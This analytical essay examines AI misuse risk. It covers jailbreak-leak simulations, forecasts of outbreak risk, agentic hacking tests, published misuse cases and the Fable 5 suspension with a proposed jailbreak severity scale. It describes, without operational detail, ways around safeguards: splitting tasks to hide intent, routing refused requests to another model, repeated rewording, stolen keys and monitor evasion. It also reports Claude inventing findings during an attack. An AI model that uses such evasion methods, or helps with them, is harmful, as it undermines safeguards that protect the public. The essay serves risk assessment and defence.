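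A simulation tested whether a one-month response is fast enough in the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. The simulated misusers start at random times. When the jailbreak appears, each keeps the progress made so far and continues at the speed of someone with an unguarded assistant. With the example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit, so a one-month response was fast enough.

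The lag exists because projects take a long time. In the worked example, someone who starts on the day of the leak needs 100 days. Only people who have already done at least 70% of the work by then can finish within the first 30 days, even if they take no days off.

The two-month margin shrinks by however long the developer takes to recognise the danger, because its month to respond begins only then. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak private may go unnoticed for some time. If the developer took ten weeks to detect the jailbreak and another month to respond, it would finish after the three months had ended.

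Misusers might also save up answers. The calculation assumes that they make a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from making more. But if a leak lasted a month, Ben could send all 300 requests at ten a day and keep the replies, so blocking the jailbreak afterwards would come too late. He can only save answers to questions he can foresee, though. He can't ask in advance why an experiment he hasn't yet done has failed, so long projects that need a lot of troubleshooting are harder to complete with saved answers.

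The simulation also keeps the number and timing of attempts the same after the leak, although a famous jailbreak might encourage more people to start. A more capable assistant would also reduce the lag. If Ben's project took 20 days instead of 100, he could start after the leak and finish before the month ended.

### From laboratory skill to outbreaks

Even a good estimate of how many novices finish a project does not measure how much harm follows. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people about this harm for the Forecasting Research Institute. They were 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

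The forecasters estimated the chance that human action would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, meaning one that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Both deliberate attacks and laboratory accidents counted. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

Parry and colleagues then described a hypothetical repeat of the Active Site laboratory trial with newer models, in which 25% of novices with models completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of those with only the internet. In that scenario, the forecasters' median probability of a major outbreak slightly more than doubled, to 0.7%. With a 50% success rate for novices using models, the median was 1.3%.

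The three medians lie close to a straight line. Suppose that 0.2 percentage points of the original risk don't depend on novices' laboratory skill, and that the other 0.1 points rise in proportion to it. A fivefold increase in skill then gives a risk of 0.7%, as in the survey, and a tenfold increase gives 1.2%, close to the survey's 1.3%. On this reading, about two-thirds of the original risk comes from sources such as accidents and trained scientists, which explains why a fivefold increase in novices' skill doesn't produce five times as many outbreaks.

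This gives a rough idea of what safeguards could achieve. If models gave novices a fivefold uplift, and a recurring evasion cost cut their success by 71%, as in the worked example, the risk would fall from 0.7% to about 0.34%. Most of the risk the models added would be gone, but the 0.2 percentage points from other sources would remain.

These are forecasters' opinions, and nobody has observed how uplift affects outbreaks. The forecasters may also have taken a strong trial result as a sign that models were helping experts too, in which case some of the predicted increase would come from experts rather than novices. As a group, they didn't expect the scenario to happen soon. After learning the real trial's results, they gave median forecasts of a 7% success rate with models if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

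Still, a small change in probability can matter when the harm is so large. Increasing the probability of an outbreak that kills 100,000 people from 0.3% to 0.7% means 400 more expected deaths in a single year.

### When one request is enough

At two hours per request, 300 requests take 75 eight-hour days, but five requests take only ten hours, and the reduction in finishers returns to 2%. If each request had a 1% chance of leading to a ban, the chance of at least one ban would be 95% over 300 requests and 5% over five.

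Clymer and colleagues say their safety case is hard to justify for harms that happen quickly, because a developer that needs a month to respond can't stop something that takes a few days. They leave such cases as an open problem. They also say that a field with many routes to harm, such as malware, is difficult to represent with one set of test requests. They suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or that closely resemble legitimate work. If red-teamers can't get the assistant to do those, it will probably resist the other harmful tasks too.

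AI agents, which plan and carry out long tasks with software tools, make the problem more common. Someone who once needed help with each step can now describe the goal and leave the steps to the agent.

In November 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could break into Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the model compromised the network in every run without human help. The network had stronger defences than those in AISI's earlier tests, and its designers had not planted a way in.

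Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model succeeded in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, and the fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. An earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, also succeeded in every run it completed, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time.

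Several test conditions favoured the model. AISI tested a pre-release version with its cyber safeguards off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network had automatic defences but no security staff monitoring it, and that a setup error gave the model more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The model had no passwords or internet connection, but it effectively started like an attacker with a foothold inside the network. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the model had less to search but also fewer ways in.

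The test therefore doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a real company from outside, or avoid detection if people were looking for it. Tests on real software and hardware showed clearer limits for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, that model succeeded on 39% of challenges rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category.

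Even so, the result removes the main source of protection in the worked example. People now need to spend two hours evading safeguards only once, instead of on every request. If an unguarded agent can do the job in about a day, 98% of people with the same average patience of 60 days will persist long enough to finish. A single evasion would have to take 600 hours to stop 71% of these people. AISI's specialists needed six hours to get past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, and novices could use a method someone else had published.

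Even a high refusal rate may not stop a user who keeps rewording a request. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, 20 attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher-risk, which may make repeated attempts harder, but a user who succeeds on the first or second try never faces those limits.

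The developer has one advantage with agents, because a single request can lead to many hours of visible work and a monitor can check each step. If the monitor had a 0.5% chance of recognising the attack at any one step, it would catch 99.3% of attacks that took 1,000 steps. That figure assumes the chances are independent, but a disguise that fools the monitor once may fool it throughout. Still, in AISI's experience with Fable 5, specialists got single answers within hours but couldn't reliably get long tasks finished, which suggests that length helps the developer.

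Monitoring helps only if the developer detects and stops the agent during the attack. The median run took 15.4 hours, so the one-month response that Clymer and colleagues consider is far too slow. Vetting customers can keep most misusers from getting the capability. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter cyber safeguards than the version AISI tested, and Thesis9 reports that OpenAI still monitors the approved security professionals who get a more permissive version.

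Other defences work even if a misuser gets past every safeguard. Clymer and colleagues represent these in the formula as a lower chance of success or a lower D, the damage from a successful attempt. Companies can use AI to find and repair flaws in their own software before an attacker's agent reaches them, and can keep backups to limit the damage from an intrusion. If such measures halve D, they halve the expected harm from both 300-request projects and one-request attacks.

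## Case reports of real misuse

Estimates of misuse risk depend on how people who want to do harm behave, and case reports are the only direct evidence of that. Most come from AI companies that examine their own users' records, and the rest come from police and from researchers who interview former militants. A case bears on uplift only if it shows what the person asked for, whether they had to get past any safeguards, whether the help was correct, and what it added to the baseline, and hardly any case shows all four.

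### Ordinary questions from violent people

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a decorated American soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before it exploded. The explosion injured seven people, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. Police found that he had used ChatGPT while planning. Fortune (2025) reported that he had looked for information on explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. He also asked how to set off explosives and where he could legally buy guns and explosive material along his route, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

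A hunter or a tourist might ask most of these questions. Even the questions about explosives were partly about a product sold legally for target practice. Nothing in the police account suggests that he used a jailbreak, and he probably didn't need one.

ChatGPT's answers probably added little. Purchase rules are public, and Livelsberger was a Green Beret, so he already knew about weapons. ChatGPT may have saved him some time, but the truck's explosion doesn't show that he needed its answers or that they were right.

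His questions look worse as a group, but a monitor that flagged the combination would also flag many harmless people who ask similar things.

*“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), from ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America that involved generative AI since the start of 2025. More than a billion people use chatbots, so some plotters would be expected to use them too, and the count doesn't show how many of the plots would have failed without them.

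The most detailed evidence from outside the companies' own records concerns Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports former members' accounts of using AI for years. According to Ingram, the study rests on 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram and a rival faction. In one story Ingram retells, fighters wanted to get motorcycles across the trench around a military base, and a chatbot gave them steps to follow. Mechanics adjusted the bikes, the riders practised until they stopped falling in, and the group took the base.

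Here the help seems to have been good enough, and the outcome is known. But almost any developer would allow a question about jumping a motorcycle over a ditch, and the skill came from practice. The group also had its own mechanics and might have worked out the same plan from videos. The story is stronger evidence of uplift than the Las Vegas case, but it still depends on former fighters' memories and has no comparison group.

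According to The Decoder, the study also found that safety filters did not reliably prevent misuse and that some former members said the group had once considered mass-casualty weapons. The group's use of AI has remained conventional.

In an April 2026 test, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress, made a more deliberate effort to get attack plans from AI models, trying Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini once each. Within 12 hours, using well-known ways around the safeguards, they had plans for bombings and attacks on the electrical grid, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). They checked the instructions through their own research and with a bomb squad commander, which is more than most jailbreak tests do. Nobody carried out the plans, and the published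 results don't compare them with what the same investigators could have found in 12 hours of web searches.

### Five cases of biological research

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases of working scientists using Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic believes these are the first such examples any company has published about its own products. All the scientists were in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, and they got access through resellers, foreign servers or disguised accounts.

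| Research | What the biology classifiers did | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to chikungunya virus that could help it spread and evade immunity | Blocked the requests for help with a grant application | Later, editing of research documents |
| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models, by its account | Study planning, data analysis and editing over several weeks |
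| Immune evasion by orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Did not block it | A complete grant application in about an hour |
| A collection of venom toxins, with software to optimise them for use as drugs | Largely did not interfere | Help building both |
| Computer redesign of various toxins | Largely did not interfere | Help with the research and with progress reports |

The scientists evaded the controls on who could use Claude, then either asked for things it was allowed to do or went elsewhere. Researchers who measure covert misuse had predicted that people would rely on permitted answers, but the scientists in the last three cases didn't have to disguise a forbidden project as a series of harmless questions. None of the five accounts describes a jailbreak that got past the biology classifiers, which were designed to keep novices from making known weapons. This work fell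 outside that purpose.

The chikungunya case shows that a refusal may achieve little when an alternative is available. The scientists' requests normally went through a platform that served dozens of biologists. Its developer built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code for a later version, which the developer presented as a fix for excessive refusals. Before launch, the developer ran a test that failed if any such request reached Claude. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that the company did not disclose which model received the requests or whether it answered them. The classifier worked, but without this information outsiders cannot tell whether it delayed the research.

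Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May, but the operator was back within days. A reseller replaces banned accounts once for all its customers, so a ban can be a tiny burden for each user.

In the bird flu case, Anthropic argues that its safeguards reduced the uplift by pushing the researcher onto weaker models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then Haiku 4.5, and it describes the help as mainly clerical. This is plausible, given how poorly weak models do on expert tasks, though the researcher may also have chosen those models because they were cheap. Anthropic made the estimate itself and didn't compare the researcher's progress with that of a similar scientist who had only the internet.

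The orthopoxvirus case is the clearest example of AI saving a lot of time. Claude Opus 5 supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. Gounder describes the project as altering the viruses to evade immune defences better, but Anthropic says the scientists meant to find the genes behind this evasion and confirm that deleting one weakens the virus. The same knowledge could help someone strengthen a virus. Still, the result was a grant application, and it is unknown whether any experiments followed.

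The cases don't establish that anyone was building a weapon. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody can determine from the report whether the research had any link to a state weapons programme. He said secrecy can be a sign of such a programme, but scientists may also hide their location just to use the best tools. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

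The report also doesn't establish that Claude's scientific advice was correct. No independent expert has assessed it, and reviewers of Anthropic's own written trials found invented data and over-optimistic plans in similar work.

All five of Anthropic's cases involve trained scientists, some with access to high-containment laboratories. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who saw the chief threat as AI lowering the barrier for less-skilled people and states. Laboratory trials also concentrate on novices. The absence of novices from Anthropic's cases may partly reflect which cases the company chose to publish, but it supports the argument that trials with experts are overdue.

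### Hackers who manage teams of agents

Cyber cases are more informative, because the model often carries out the attack itself and the developer can see many of the results.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported on a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group split its attacks on about 30 organisations into tasks that each looked legitimate. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work, and people made a handful of decisions in each attack. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

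By 2026, Anthropic was finding spies, criminals and activists working this way. One French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, used Claude to attack European political parties, news outlets and research institutes. A framework of agents did the reconnaissance, read code and tested ways to break in. The activist targeted 42 organisations, and at least 14 had their internal systems breached. The stolen material included about 140,000 records containing people's political opinions.

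This is much stronger evidence of harm than a set of transcripts about biology, because the data left the victims' systems. Anthropic believes that such a campaign would have required many skilled people a year earlier, but it has no baseline for what this activist could have done with ordinary hacking tools.

AI seems to help attackers mainly by adding labour. Anthropic notes that none of the operations depended on an entirely new kind of attack. If a lone hacker could attack five organisations by hand and 42 with a team of agents, and a third of the attempts succeeded either way, the number of victims would rise from one or two to 14, even though the hacker would be no more skilled at any single break-in. A test that measures only whether a model can teach someone a new technique would not detect that increase.

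In the benchmark of covert misuse, an attacker divides a task to hide its purpose from a guarded model. People in the later cases divided their tasks differently. A group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, had a lead agent split its work among many other agents so that they could run at the same time. The agents kept records between sessions, and some continued working while the operators were away. The operators still chose the targets and reviewed the results.

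These attackers also built ways to catch false results. The undergraduates' group told its agents to provide evidence for each supposed flaw and tested attacks on its own copies of the product. The activist had several AI models check each other's findings, and another group's software retested each discovery before including it in a report. Such checks take little effort on a computer, which helps explain why models that make mistakes can still be useful to hackers.

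Anthropic's cases show trained people getting more done with AI, which is weaker evidence than its conclusion that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers would need. One of the two undergraduates had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking, and another case involves an operation that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage. The cases don't show whether a real novice could run such a campaign, but agents that complete whole tasks unaided, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in AISI's simulated network, suggest that novices may soon be able to.

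Fast attacks leave developers little time to detect misuse and respond. One attacker went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. The activist, however, worked for a month using stolen access keys, the passwords that let a customer's software use Claude. Activity under a stolen key appears to come from the legitimate customer, who also pays for it. This makes account monitoring and customer vetting less effective.

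### A rocket test and an audience that never came

Most developers' reports don't cover what happens after the user's work leaves the computer. In one of Anthropic's cases, though, the users came back and revealed what had happened.

A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, with separate copies of the model writing code, doing research and reviewing the results. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but others got through because the members hid the software's purpose and spread the work over many sessions. The group test-fired a guided rocket and within hours asked Claude why the test had apparently failed.

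Software is only part of a weapon, and the failed test doesn't show whether the fault was in Claude's code or the hardware. The group may still have gained from Claude's help, since engineers expect early tests to fail. It had also built simulation tools that work without Claude before Anthropic banned its accounts, so it kept some of the benefit of that help after the ban.

Propaganda shows a similar gap between output and effect. A French advertising agency used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news websites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Judged by the number of harmful texts, the operation would rank among the most successful in the report, but most of the articles Anthropic examined drew little visible response from real readers.

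### Why cases can't be counted like trial results

A developer sees only what people do with its own models. Livelsberger's ChatGPT questions would not have appeared in Anthropic's records, and no company sees what someone does with an open-weight model at home. Some commercial customers, including the biology platform, use services under which the developer agrees not to keep their conversations. A developer can also be wrong about who is using its models. Anthropic accuses two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of secretly passing their own customers' requests to Claude, which would mean that some of the people in its records believed they were using another model.

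Companies then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its examples are the most notable and novel it found, not typical ones, so they don't show how common any kind of misuse is. It also has commercial reasons to present itself as vigilant and to draw attention to Chinese rivals' conduct. These motives don't make the cases false, but outsiders can check few of them.

Case reports probably underrepresent skilled misusers. Suppose 90 clumsy misusers and 10 skilled ones are active, and a developer detects half of the clumsy ones and a tenth of the skilled ones. It finds 45 clumsy misusers and one skilled one. Its staff might conclude that about 2% of misusers are skilled, when the real share is 10%, and the misusers it missed could be the most dangerous.

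A case report, unlike a controlled trial, has no comparison group, so a developer can't observe what would have happened without its model. Even with a complete record of an attack that used AI, the developer can't tell how much the AI mattered.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence. Suppose capable models have been available for two years and major AI-enabled attacks occur at random, on average once every four years. The chance of seeing none in those two years is about 61%. Two years without an attack rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1.5 a year.

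The absence could also have several causes. Safeguards may be working, models may not yet help enough, or few people may both want to commit such attacks and have the means to try. Safeguards are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because weakly guarded models have been available throughout. If many capable people had lacked only a compliant model, some could have paid the small sum that FAR.AI estimated for jailbreaking Grok 4.5. This argument is weaker for biology, where FAR.AI's random search found no universal jailbreaks. It is also weaker if the models that are easy to jailbreak were not the ones that could help most.

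### How a first major attack might happen

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), written for Harvard's Belfer Center, makes nine falsifiable predictions about the first major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack that AI enables. Juelich, who interviewed the former Boko Haram members, is a co-author. Casper told Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that they define a major attack as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. He expects that the attacker will probably use either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one.

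Much of the case evidence fits a pattern of misusers turning to models with weaker safeguards. The biology platform sent blocked requests to a more permissive model. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable by collecting its answers, then gave up and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because its staff judged their safeguards weaker. Apart from one attempt at copying, none of the misuse in Anthropic's report involved Fable or the related Mythos models. But Fable became available only in June, and the report covers December 2025 to August 2026, so misusers had less time to try it.

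The people in these cases often moved to another model, whereas red-team tests assume an attacker who keeps trying to get past one model's safeguards.

In the orthopoxvirus case, a well-guarded model gave substantial help because the request was permitted. A scientist who used such help in an attack would prove Casper's expectation wrong without using a jailbreak.

The predictions also leave out attacks with conventional weapons or explosives, the most common kind of violence in the cases. Boko Haram, the Yemeni group and Livelsberger all used such weapons, and a bombing that killed 60 people would meet the predictions' size threshold but not their description. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) calls on AI companies to treat conventional threats as about as important as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. The cases support giving conventional threats more attention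 than they get, but can't show whether they deserve equal attention, because a single epidemic could kill more people than many bombings.

Testing Casper's prediction will require a definition of "poorly safeguarded" that is agreed now, because after an attack almost any model the attacker used will look poorly safeguarded. For example, a closed model could count as poorly safeguarded if a universal jailbreak in the relevant domain costs less than $1,000 to find. On FAR.AI's figures from July 2026, Grok 4.5 would have counted as poorly safeguarded for cyberattacks and Fable 5 would not.

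## The Fable 5 suspension and the rating of jailbreaks by what they enable

In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was and had no agreed scale for rating it. Anthropic's two newest models went offline for nearly three weeks. Anthropic then proposed a scale that rates a jailbreak by what it lets an attacker do.

### From release to return

| Date in 2026 | Event |
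|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to vetted partners |
| Friday 12 June | The government barred foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone |
| Friday 26 June | The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations |
| Tuesday 30 June | The government lifted the controls |
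| Wednesday 1 July | Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide |

The order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to CNAS, officials heard of similar results from several other companies, and the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Nobody had used export controls to restrict an AI model before.

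The government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. Anthropic said that day, in a statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison, who was running a script to see when the model stopped answering, lost access at 9:59 p.m.

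Two weeks of talks followed. In a letter on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The controls ended after an interruption of 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick then said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model, Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported. CyberScoop described an agreement to deploy both models with new guardrails and classifiers. Bove (2026) called the result "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

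Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and to commit staff and computing power to joint research.

### A credible report of a jailbreak that may have added nothing

Anthropic called the method "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Both descriptions can be true, because a credible report that a jailbreak works doesn't establish how much it unlocks.

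The government has not published its reasoning, so we have to infer its standard from what it did. It acted on a bypass without publishing any finding about what the bypass enabled. That suggests a standard close to Target A, under which a single forbidden output counts as a failure. Anthropic argued from something like Target B, which allows some forbidden outputs and depends on how much reliable help misusers can extract with the resources they have.

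Anthropic's main evidence was a comparison with other models. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of those flaws. If so, the outputs in Amazon's report gave an attacker no uplift.

Katie Moussouris, a security expert who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, read the report at Anthropic's request and says the company didn't pay her. In the passages Willison quotes, she explains that Fable refused to review some code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the fixes into scripts that tested them. Moussouris argues that defenders do this work every day, and that Anthropic can't remove the ability without making the model worse at repairing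 software.

But the comparison doesn't show how far the jailbreak could go. By Moussouris's account, the code contained flaws that were already public and others that the researchers had planted. If weak models can find all of those, they could match Fable's results even if the jailbreak unlocked everything Fable can do. A better test would use flaws that only Fable can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the model's unique abilities, but its account describes reproducing the reported results, not running a test of that kind.

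Officials had some reason for caution. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards. The demonstration code was also a failure by Anthropic's own rules, because Fable's classifiers are supposed to block the automatic writing of exploits.

The order did not suit either target well, though. Export controls apply to foreigners, so if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal with the jailbreak could have kept using Fable. The order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to get past. This suggests officials were worried about who could use the model's abilities at all. Mythos 5 returned to approved organisations before Fable 5 returned to the public, which is consistent with that reading.

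The severity of the response also did not match the breadth of the jailbreak. In April, Britain's AISI had found a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks in GPT-5.5, but no export control followed. Fable's greater ability might justify the difference. Personal friction may also have influenced the response. Willison quotes an Axios story in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the solution might simply be a change of attitude, so that nobody felt dismissed.

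Perfect resistance was never on offer. In June 2026, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. CAISI, the department's AI testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, judged them extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging. If Anthropic is right that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, the new classifier hinders honest programmers while doing little or nothing to reduce uplift.

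### How the proposed scale works

Anthropic outlined its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale on 30 June and published a fuller draft within days. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (none, or "informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

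A rater scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or significantly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many kinds of target or attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
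| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or almost as easy to find as if it were |

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at getting what you want from a language model. Anthropic lowers the score for capability gain if only some of a jailbreak's many outputs work, because the attacker then has to supply the judgment that the model was supposed to replace. Ben, the novice in the earlier examples, would struggle to do that.

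If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise the rater adds the four scores to get an initial level, which can go up but not down. A rater might raise it because one output is dangerous enough by itself, because the developer has no quick fix, or because the jailbreak is worse when combined with others.

Mitchell (2026) reported some of Anthropic's example ratings in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. A public prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4. A database attack copied from common tutorials rates CJS-0, as does a jailbreak that finds the Log4Shell flaw, because every scanner now detects it.

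The four axes correspond closely to Target B, which requires that F + n × c exceed W for every misuser who matters. A jailbreak that is hard to discover has a high one-off cost, F, and one that is hard to weaponize has a high cost per request, c. A narrow jailbreak leaves many of the n requests unanswered. If the capability gain is small, W, the most a misuser would spend, is low. However, the scale rates one jailbreak at a time, while Target B covers everything that stands between a misuser and the model's help. The axes also leave out how many people want to misuse the model and how long they will keep trying, and the values for both in quantitative risk models are guesses.

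### Adding up the scores

Adding the scores is probably meant to multiply the risks, since Anthropic describes the scale as logarithmic "in spirit". If every point on every axis stands for, say, a tripling of the risk, then adding points multiplies risks, just as adding logarithms multiplies numbers. Multiplying seems right because a jailbreak that nobody can find does no harm, however powerful it is.

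Adding the scores works only if a point means about the same on each axis. A jailbreak that scores 1 for capability gain and 2 on each of the other axes totals 7, and so does one that scores 4 for capability gain and 1 on each of the others. The first gives many people a little help, and the second gives a few people expert-level help. Whether they are equally dangerous depends on how many people in each group want to do harm, and Anthropic's draft contains no evidence on that.

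Secrecy can also lower a score too far. If a government team finds a jailbreak in six hours and tells only the developer, the jailbreak can score zero for discoverability under the draft. But criminals with similar skills might find it just as quickly, or might already have it. It would be safer to base the score on how much work the search took, regardless of whether the finder kept the jailbreak secret.

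The choice of baseline matters more than either of these problems, because a zero for capability gain overrides everything else. The draft compares a jailbreak with what is widely available at the time of the rating, so the Amazon jailbreak would be CJS-0 on Anthropic's evidence. If a rival released an equally capable model with no safeguards, a universal jailbreak of Fable would also drop to CJS-0 the same day, even though attackers would have more help than before. That is reasonable for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it would be a bad way to tell a government how much danger AI poses.

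Anthropic's rules about what Fable may do use the same baseline. The company sorts cyber requests into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Finding a flaw is high-risk if other widely available models would miss it, and Fable's classifiers are meant to block that work. If other models can already find the flaw, the work is low-risk, and Anthropic expects to allow much of it. So the definition of a forbidden output depends partly on uplift, and a classifier has to estimate that uplift before anyone knows what flaw the model will find.

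### Several narrow jailbreaks at once

A narrow jailbreak scores low for breadth, and one that works on a single vulnerability scores zero. But an attacker with several narrow jailbreaks may be able to do as much as someone with a universal one. Suppose an intrusion has five stages, each needing its own narrow jailbreak. An attacker with four of them cannot finish the intrusion without the fifth, which may score no higher than the others.

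How often all five stages are open at once depends on how fast the developer blocks each method. Suppose a new method for a stage appears, on average, 20 days after the last one was blocked, and the developer blocks it after 10. Each stage is then open a third of the time, and if the stages are independent, all five are open together about 0.4% of the time. If blocking takes 60 days, each is open three-quarters of the time, and all five together about 24% of the time. An attacker who can finish one stage and wait for the next doesn't need them all open at once, and could use a different company's model for some stages.

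Anthropic's draft deals with this by letting the rater raise a jailbreak's level when it links up with "other open findings", which requires the rater to know about those findings. A developer can list the jailbreaks reported to it, but not the ones that attackers keep private or that researchers have reported only to its competitors.

### Who should do the rating

The draft doesn't assign the rating to anyone independent, so developers would presumably rate jailbreaks of their own models. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that self-rating already works badly. Developers grade reports by rubrics that outsiders often can't see, and one company might give its top severity rating to a finding that another would consider minor. Developers also like to boast that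 their models survived red-team tests, which gives them a reason to play down a successful attack.

Gleave's organisation tests models for developers and would probably gain from more outside testing, but the argument about incentives doesn't depend on who makes it. In the Fable dispute, for example, Anthropic had two products offline when it ran the comparison that put the capability gain at zero. It did name the other models, so anyone with access to the report could repeat the comparison. The rule that a level can't go down also limits how much a developer can play down a jailbreak afterwards, but it doesn't prevent low scores on the axes themselves.

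Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale and want the other developers to join and extend it to other catastrophic risks. They also want each company to publish its rubric and allow appeals to an independent expert. If a company overrules the expert, they want its leaders to have to sign off and the override to appear in published statistics. In the longer term, they propose a clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC, which has taken reports of software flaws since 1988 and coordinates fixes among the affected companies. The clearinghouse would grade every jailbreak by one standard, tell all affected developers and the government at the same time, and let researchers publish after a limited delay.

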